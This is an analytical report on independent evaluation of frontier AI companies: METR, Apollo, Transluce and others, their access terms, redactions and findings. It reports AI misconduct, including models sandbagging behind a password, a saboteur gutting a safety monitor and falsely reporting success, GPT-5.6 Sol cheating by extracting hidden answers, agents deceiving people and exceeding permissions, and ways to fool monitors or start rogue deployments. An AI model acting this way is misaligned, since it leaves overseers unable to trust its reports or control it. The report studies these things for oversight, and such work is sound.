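The task was easier than a real audit because the instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for, and a short program written for the purpose found all 24. An auditor can also explore a model with 25 inputs quite thoroughly, whereas a frontier model accepts any text, which is the situation that worried Casper and colleagues.

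### Models that hide what they can do

Tests for dangerous abilities rely on the model performing as well as it can. If a model deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging, it would look safer than it is. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran to test whether evaluators could detect sandbagging.

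A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Some were sandbaggers, which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the organizers prove that these models had the ability. The other models were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to attract suspicion. A second team then had to identify the sandbaggers. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are simple detectors of signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

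The evaluators could not reliably distinguish the sandbagging models from the honest ones in either phase. Probes seemed more promising than black-box methods, but the models' odd habits interfered with their results. White-box access therefore did not make detection reliable, at least with the methods available in 2025.

Further training was the most useful technique. After training on a single correct answer to a test question, the sandbagging models performed to their full ability. Some honest models also improved, so an evaluator couldn't treat improvement as proof of sandbagging. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model is doesn't need that proof and can just train the model briefly and test it again. An outsider can do this only if the company allows training, so the contest supports Casper and colleagues on this point.

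The contest was a hard test in one respect, because the red team trained its models specifically to fool evaluators, as a malicious developer might. A model that learned to do this by accident could be easier to catch. The contest had only one team of evaluators and ten models, including the practice round, so it can't provide a reliable detection rate.

Anthropic tried an easier version in January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the problem was solved. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher with two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly.

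On its own, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually recognized the incriminating conversations individually, but that evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. An outside evaluator who receives only a company's summary scores could easily miss a saboteur for the same reason. Giving evaluators the individual transcripts would put little burden on the company and might matter more than giving them the weights.

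### AI auditors with the same blind spots

As AI agents do more of the auditing, independence depends on more than money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* examines whether the auditor and the system under audit share components, such as an underlying model, that would make both fail together. For example, a company might have one copy of its model write code and another copy review it. If the first copy fails to identify a certain kind of bug as dangerous, the second probably will too.

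Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose a system overlooks 20 percent of its own faults, and an AI auditor also misses 20 percent of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a fault only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 12 percent:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.12

Three times as many faults would get through, even though the auditor is just as good as before. The agent in AuditBench was a Claude model investigating versions of Llama, so it at least belonged to a different family. A rule on auditor independence could require the auditing model to come from a different family than the model it audits.

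### How much a clean report should reassure anyone

Suppose that one new model in ten has a serious flaw, and that evaluators never raise a false alarm. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are flawed. An evaluator with shallow access who detects 30 percent of the flawed models would catch 30 and give the other 970 models a clean report. Of those 970, 70 are flawed, or 7.2 percent. A clean report therefore lowers the chance of a serious flaw only slightly, from 10 percent to 7.2 percent, but the developer may still quote it in advertising.

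An evaluator who detects 90 percent of flaws would give 910 clean reports, and only 10 of those models would be flawed, or 1.1 percent. In general, if the evaluator detects a share *d* of flaws, the chance that a model with a clean report is flawed is:

0.1 × (1 − *d*) / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − *d*))

Deeper access would do little good if the evaluator had a strong reason to keep quiet about what it found. If the evaluator that detects 90 percent of flaws reported only a third of what it found, in order to keep its client, it would report 30 flaws out of 100. The chance of a flaw after a clean report would then be 7.2 percent, the same as for the evaluator with shallow access. The assumed reporting rate is similar to what happened under the old system in Gujarat, where auditors reported only about a third as many violations as the engineers found.

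The assumption of no false alarms is less realistic. In Liu and Yang's experiment, GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models without a planted flaw. Many of the problems were real but trivial, and 15 percent of all the reports that Liu and Yang could check described something that wasn't in the model. If a regulator treated any listed problem as a warning, an evaluator like this would flag at least 96 of the 100 flawed models, but also about 790 of the 900 sound ones. A warning would raise the chance of a serious flaw from 10 percent to only about 11. The order of the list would help, since GPT-6 Astra put the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 runs where it found it. But on a sound model a trivial problem would come first, and the regulator would still need to check whether it mattered.

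Readers of an audit report can't do this arithmetic without the evaluator's detection and false alarm rates, which reports on real models seldom give. Evaluators could estimate both rates by testing themselves on a mix of sound models and models with planted flaws. The estimates would probably be too optimistic, because people can only plant the kinds of flaws they have already thought of.

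## What outside evaluators found inside AI companies

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they know what evaluators should find, but nobody knows this in advance about a real company. The evidence from inside AI developers therefore consists of case reports, which describe one company or model in detail and have little to compare it with.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, so it lacks the financial incentive to please companies that spoiled pollution audits in Gujarat. But it still needs companies to give it access. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists since 2023, 12 were partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their weights.

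### Whether agents could slip out of control at four companies

METR's widest assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, for instance by writing and running code. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

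Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before it gives its answer. Developers often show customers only a summary of this text, which could leave out a plan to cheat. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored their agents and how quickly their models were improving.

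METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To judge means, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. Agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which an agent would need to stay hidden.

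METR drew its evidence on agents' motives from companies' public documents, incidents the companies reported privately, and cheating in its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain lasting power. This behavior looks more like cutting corners than plotting, though an agent that cuts corners might still launch unauthorized copies of itself to finish a job.

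As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring systems had caught many incidents, but they varied in quality, and an agent could disable or fool some of them. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its internal monitoring, and METR's *Updates* lists a similar test at OpenAI in October. The companies' best models at the time could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so a monitor that read the chain of thought would probably notice a plan to escape.

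METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. Those months have passed, so METR's conclusion about the limits on robustness may be out of date. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

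METR acknowledges that this assessment has limits. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but any of them could withdraw without METR disclosing it until they approved the release of their private information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. Companies could also redact or anonymize private information, and METR noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

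METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It rarely fought redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The lack of comparisons is probably the biggest loss for a regulator. If one company monitored its agents much less carefully than the other three, a regulator would want to know which.

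Readers can check part of METR's work, since METR put a list of incidents online and anyone can run public benchmarks on released models. Readers have to trust METR about what the companies said in private. But METR states that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, so readers can at least follow the main argument.

### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

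METR's next large assessment went deeper into a single company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic, as described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees. This matters for oversight because if each model helps to build the next one, outsiders may have less and less time to examine a model before its successor replaces it.

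Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, figures on computing power and forecasts for a future model, but could decline individual requests. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it examined the company's measurements and made none of its own.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) accurately summarized the finding as development "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, but left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

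The evidence that METR could publish is based largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval makes the estimate look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the analysis. Estimates under other assumptions ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks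 less than its competitors do.

Access to internal data made a difference. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. The scores of the unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which nobody could work out from launch dates.

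METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. The staff it interviewed disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

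In informal polls on Slack, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR rightly treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for the results.

The worst problem for readers is that most of METR's best evidence was redacted. The company told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to say where redactions affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

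Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This may be the most consequential claim in the assessment, but outsiders can't check it because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders can reanalyze the benchmark scores of public models, but these support a weaker conclusion than METR's.

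Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's commercial concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of what speeds up its research would help competitors. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Wide review is most useful for this kind of evidence, but only one small outside team got to read it.

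### What Anthropic had told the public

In August, Anthropic published a risk report on the dangers its own models posed up to mid-July. The company said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

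Brinsa adds that one indicator in that version pointed to a speedup of 1.97 by METR's calculation. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two", which seems fair. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best guess, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 and would not have learned that the company's speedup might already have passed two.

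METR's estimate doesn't prove the public sentence false, because the two concern different comparisons. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes Anthropic's claim as a comparison with how fast its research would go without AI. METR compared the current rate of progress with the earlier rate. If progress has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, then Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old rate without AI. AI would therefore be multiplying its speed by about 1.7:

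2 / 1.2 ≈ 1.7

So progress could be twice as fast as before while AI's own contribution remained below a factor of two. (The 80 percent is METR's guess, and its estimate is for October, three months after the period that Anthropic's report covered.)

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets this threshold when capabilities advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Judging from the public text, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a filing for its planned stock market listing, the company said only that it "may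 imminently meet" the threshold.

METR's evidence can't settle this disagreement. The estimate is two, but the true value might be 1.3 or 3, so it doesn't show whether a company has passed two. A threshold in a safety policy works best if outsiders can measure it, and even a team with three months of access could only estimate this one roughly.

### Reviewing a company's argument

METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In these reviews, it judges whether Anthropic's evidence supports its conclusions, rather than assessing the risk independently.

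The first review concerned the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly acts against the people using it. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2025) read drafts with and without redactions and asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. Both documents went through several revisions as a result. Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. METR (2026), again working from an unredacted copy, thought it generally presented its evidence clearly.

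METR was much more critical of another Anthropic report from February, which argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before automating it completely.

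METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion. It said that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but by then its own tests had found that the model could not do research in key domains, and no one had publicly reported the model automating such a domain. Anthropic's conclusion was probably true even though the argument for it was bad, and METR could tell only because it had other evidence.

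METR published reviews of both Anthropic's original public report and the expected revisions to it, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. Readers can therefore see what the criticism achieved, but not everything behind the company's case, because it relied heavily on private evidence. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

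METR reviewed the same topic in Anthropic's August report as part of its longer assessment. This time, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it concerns, which limits its use as an early warning.

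According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the August report, Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous content. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its assessment of chemical and biological risks as a result. No test of a model's abilities would have revealed the gap. An outsider who checked each month whether the filters were running might have found it much sooner, without access to the weights.

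### Testing GPT-5.6 Sol before release

Unlike a review, a test of a model produces new evidence. That evidence can be hard to interpret, as METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

METR (2026) had remote access to the final model, its raw chain of thought, and a version it calls "railfree", presumably one with the usual safeguards removed. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

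The model cheated too much for METR to get a reliable number. It exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbade, and METR detected this more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the final tests would be. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

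| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR's standard method is to count cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring whether the model does useful work. But it could understate the danger, because a model that finds hidden source code has shown a skill an attacker would want. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

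METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. METR had tested the model itself, but it based this main conclusion about risk on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

Because the model cheated openly and OpenAI detected and reported it, METR thought OpenAI would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR might therefore worry more if the next model behaved better, since training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR says a traditional test before release can't rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

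Another evaluator's result makes this less reassuring. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to state that it was being tested. METR saw the new model reason extensively about the test environment, so it may have recognized tests but mentioned them less, rather than being worse at recognizing them.

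METR's published summary includes the three estimates, the method and the examples of cheating, which is more than readers got from the assessment of Anthropic. But OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR says OpenAI's review changed none of its conclusions, and warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### A government test with the safeguards off

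On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practicing attacks. Both OpenAI models broke into this one without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

The institute tested the models with OpenAI's safeguards off, so it could measure abilities that refusals might have hidden from someone with an ordinary account. It could therefore say that the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cybersecurity. The tests didn't measure how well the safeguards would stop an attacker. They also don't show that the models could break into a well-defended company, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

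### Whether findings change what companies do

The easiest effects of METR's work to trace are changes to documents and tests. Anthropic revised its first sabotage report during METR's review. METR also made recommendations about OpenAI's safety experiments on gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and later published them with OpenAI's follow-up.

None of the METR assessments described here appears to have delayed or stopped a release, and most were badly timed to do so. METR designed the Frontier Risk Report to be repeated periodically, independently of any launch. It finished its critical review of the case for Opus 4.6 in May, when the model was already on the market. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested before release, but METR's conclusions gave OpenAI no reason to wait. The model's first release was limited because of the government's access process, which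 OpenAI called a short-term step, not because of anything a tester had found.

Government evaluators have a somewhat better record. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American institutes found safety problems before release and that the developers fixed them. The evaluations therefore changed a deployed product, even if the launch went ahead.

In June 2026, another company's claims about a jailbreak apparently contributed to the export controls that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market. Nobody had published or properly tested those claims. METR's months of careful work have had no comparable effect, and the difference was that in the jailbreak case the government could give an order.

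Public cases probably understate evaluators' influence. A company that postpones a model after a private warning has little reason to announce it, and the evaluator may not be allowed to. Companies might also fix problems before an evaluator arrives, much as the backers of a camera grant in Oakland withdrew it before the council voted.

Evaluators can also influence decisions through lawmakers. METR says its president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate in September about incidents involving AI agents. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that members could read the full, unredacted assessment. This would not reveal Anthropic's research methods to its competitors, provided that Congress kept them confidential. Lawmakers would then have the evidence that METR considered most important, but they would need technical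 staff to interpret it.

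## The terms companies set on access, publication and payment

METR could tell the public roughly how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but had to leave out most of the best evidence because their agreement let Anthropic remove it. No US federal law sets the terms of such agreements. Each developer chooses its evaluators and negotiates with them separately, so the agreements differ on what evaluators may see, what they may publish and who pays them.

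### September's promises and the White House accord

In July 2026 several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack alarmed the public, and in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise on 12 September.

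Both companies also promised evaluators freedom to publish. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But by 13 October, two people familiar with the negotiations had told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources were anonymous, and because the talks were still going on, their account shows only what the companies asked for, not what they got. The terms the companies and evaluators have since published are better evidence.

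The companies' joint pledge to the government commits them to less. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Anthropic describes it, companies promised to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators". An evaluator, unlike an auditor, can test whatever the two sides agree on, so a company could apparently keep this promise with a short, narrow pilot. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's much stronger pledge.

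### What evaluators may see, and for how long

METR has the widest access of any evaluator whose terms are public. Six of its staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

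OpenAI's agreements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking in its models. Its staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read safety documents and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should make an unreasonable refusal more embarrassing.

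| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Sensitive material in categories set in advance | Confidential information, and staff remarks that nobody can confirm | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
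| Whether the evaluator can disclose the effect of redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apollo Research's team of six will have more time than METR had for its study of Anthropic's research speed, with almost four times as many hours if all six work full-time for four months. But extra hours can't make up for missing access. Apollo says OpenAI narrowed the pilot (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). As a result, Apollo may be unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

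Transluce's six weeks begin in early December and run through the Christmas holidays, which shortens the working time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

Evaluators also need to talk to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's evaluators can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. An engineer who wanted to report a problem would therefore have to do it with the company's knowledge. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this work, and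 that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

### Who chooses the questions

OpenAI and Apollo have agreed on four claims to test: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A clear answer on any of these would be valuable, but an evaluator who spends four months on agreed claims has little time to look for problems that nobody has thought to make a claim about.

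METR's agreement with OpenAI is narrower in scope but gives METR more freedom within it. OpenAI chose the subject, its largest run of reinforcement learning to date (training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for success). Within that run, METR sets its own priorities. It can test versions of the model saved at different stages and search the monitoring records for misbehavior that OpenAI missed. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to another METR test of its monitoring.

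The agreement with Goodfire, a company that analyzes the internal workings of models, is hardly oversight. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. The work may still make the models safer, but OpenAI should not count it as independent evaluation.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should check companies' claims less and investigate more on their own. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. If so, an evaluator who can only check a company's claims will miss whatever the company leaves out. Cotra works at METR, which does this kind of investigation, but the argument seems right while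 the science is so young.

### Who controls the report

Anthropic's terms for METR changed quickly in 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let the company veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. Under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, it can't veto METR's findings and can require redactions only within categories of sensitive information defined in advance, though it decides what belongs in each category.

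METR's study of research speed, published three weeks after that announcement, describes a broader right to redact any non-public information. METR had begun the work in August, so older terms may have applied. The review that Anthropic could have suppressed appeared without redactions, but Jurkovic and colleagues had read only one internal document for it. The later team saw far more, and redactions removed most of the key evidence from its study. Deeper access doesn't necessarily give the public more to read, because the company also has more to redact.

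A veto can also affect a report even if the company never uses it, because an evaluator who knows the company could block publication has a reason to soften the draft. Readers can't detect this softening, so removing the veto in October was an improvement.

Under the approach to risk assessment that METR published in October, its main protection is the right to state whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. Apollo Research and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Apollo's terms also stop OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. This rule is useful, but a company can usually find another reason to remove an embarrassing fact, such as that it reveals how the monitoring works.

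OpenAI "requests" redactions, while Anthropic can "require" them, but the difference may be small in practice. If Transluce objects to a redaction, it must first raise the objection with its contact at OpenAI. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls the committee independent, and it may well be independent of the managers, but it is still part of the organization being assessed.

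Two of OpenAI's terms go beyond ordinary redaction. One forbids Apollo to publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in October. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it would have to ask OpenAI, and if OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report only the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, since an engineer might be thinking of the wrong week. But by asking for confirmation, Apollo would reveal what someone had said, and with a short list of approved employees, OpenAI might easily guess who.

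The other term forbids Transluce to publish any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. If such a model deceived its testers, Transluce could not disclose this in its public report. OpenAI's board committee would still learn of it, because Transluce will give the committee its complete findings. The ban would be easier to defend if it expired after a few months, when the secret would have less commercial value.

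OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Security researchers often accept such delays so that a company can fix a flaw before attackers learn of it. That reason doesn't apply to a finding about a company's conduct, such as that it ignored its own alarm, because there is no flaw to fix before publication.

Evaluators set some confidentiality rules for themselves. METR gives unreleased models codenames such as "playful-panda", and within METR only those working on an evaluation can see the model's output. Under its policy, staff should not use non-public information to comment on AI companies, and should avoid saying, for example, that no company has anything close to a certain ability, except in official communications. Companies would not share much without these rules. But the rules also prevent staff who notice something worrying from warning the public informally, so the wording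 of the official report matters more.

### Who pays

METR relies on donations and took no payment for the study of Anthropic's research speed. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which developers measure the use of a model), which METR used mostly to analyze data. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the cost of computing and provide devices and office space. Evaluators can hardly avoid this kind of help, because unreleased models run only on machines that the developer controls, but it lets the developer influence how many tests they can run.

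By contrast, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that staff from the consulting firm Accenture will work inside Anthropic, where they will red-team its newest models, assess their alignment and test safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it said when announcing the arrangement on 18 September that the money should come from a pool or from governments, and that neither source existed yet.

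Factories in Gujarat also paid their own auditors, with poor results. Accenture has many other clients, so it could afford to lose Anthropic's fees more easily than a small audit firm could a factory's. But it has another reason to be lenient, because it makes money from Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture professionals would be trained on Claude and that the two companies were forming a joint business group to help other firms use it. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, they would be telling its clients that it had sold them a risky product.

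In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine or be financially or operationally dependent on it. Accenture meets that test only on a narrow reading of "dependent". Anthropic disclosed the payment, but disclosure won't make the reports more accurate.

Donations remove the payment problem but not every conflict of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. During the Anthropic study, one member of METR's team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. OpenAI has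 rules on disclosing conflicts and on cool-off periods, which presumably make people wait before moving between certain jobs. Such rules also limit evaluators' job options, because AI companies are among the few other employers that want their skills.

### Who can end the arrangement

Anthropic likens METR's team to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. In the Just Security article *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Gyges answers a similar question about METR with a flat no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

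Gyges is right about the authority. Partway through METR's study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. METR was at least able to report the cancellation. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions.

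An evaluator that the company can dismiss is a weak check, but it can still tell the public things the company would rather play down. METR, for example, publicly contradicted Anthropic on whether the company's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic's own staff could not have done that as credibly. Nobody has yet tested whether an evaluator would keep doing this when a finding could cost the company billions of dollars.

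OpenAI's agreements are all pilots or first phases, which gives evaluators a particular reason to be careful. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027 and will be negotiating for it around the time it publishes its first report. A multi-year contract would reduce this pressure, especially if the company could end it early only for a stated reason.

### The companies' reasons for limits

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. According to Reuters, the companies also fear that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to competitors. The companies discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

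The fear of leaks is reasonable. An evaluator who has worked inside two competing companies knows things that either would pay a great deal for, and may not remember where each idea came from. But with so few qualified evaluators, a ban on whole organizations would leave some developers with nobody to examine them. Applying the ban to individuals would make more sense, because METR could then send different people to each company. Observers would do more damage than a ban on individuals, because employees won't speak frankly in front of a colleague who reports to management. A log of which files the evaluators opened would protect most secrets without affecting interviews.

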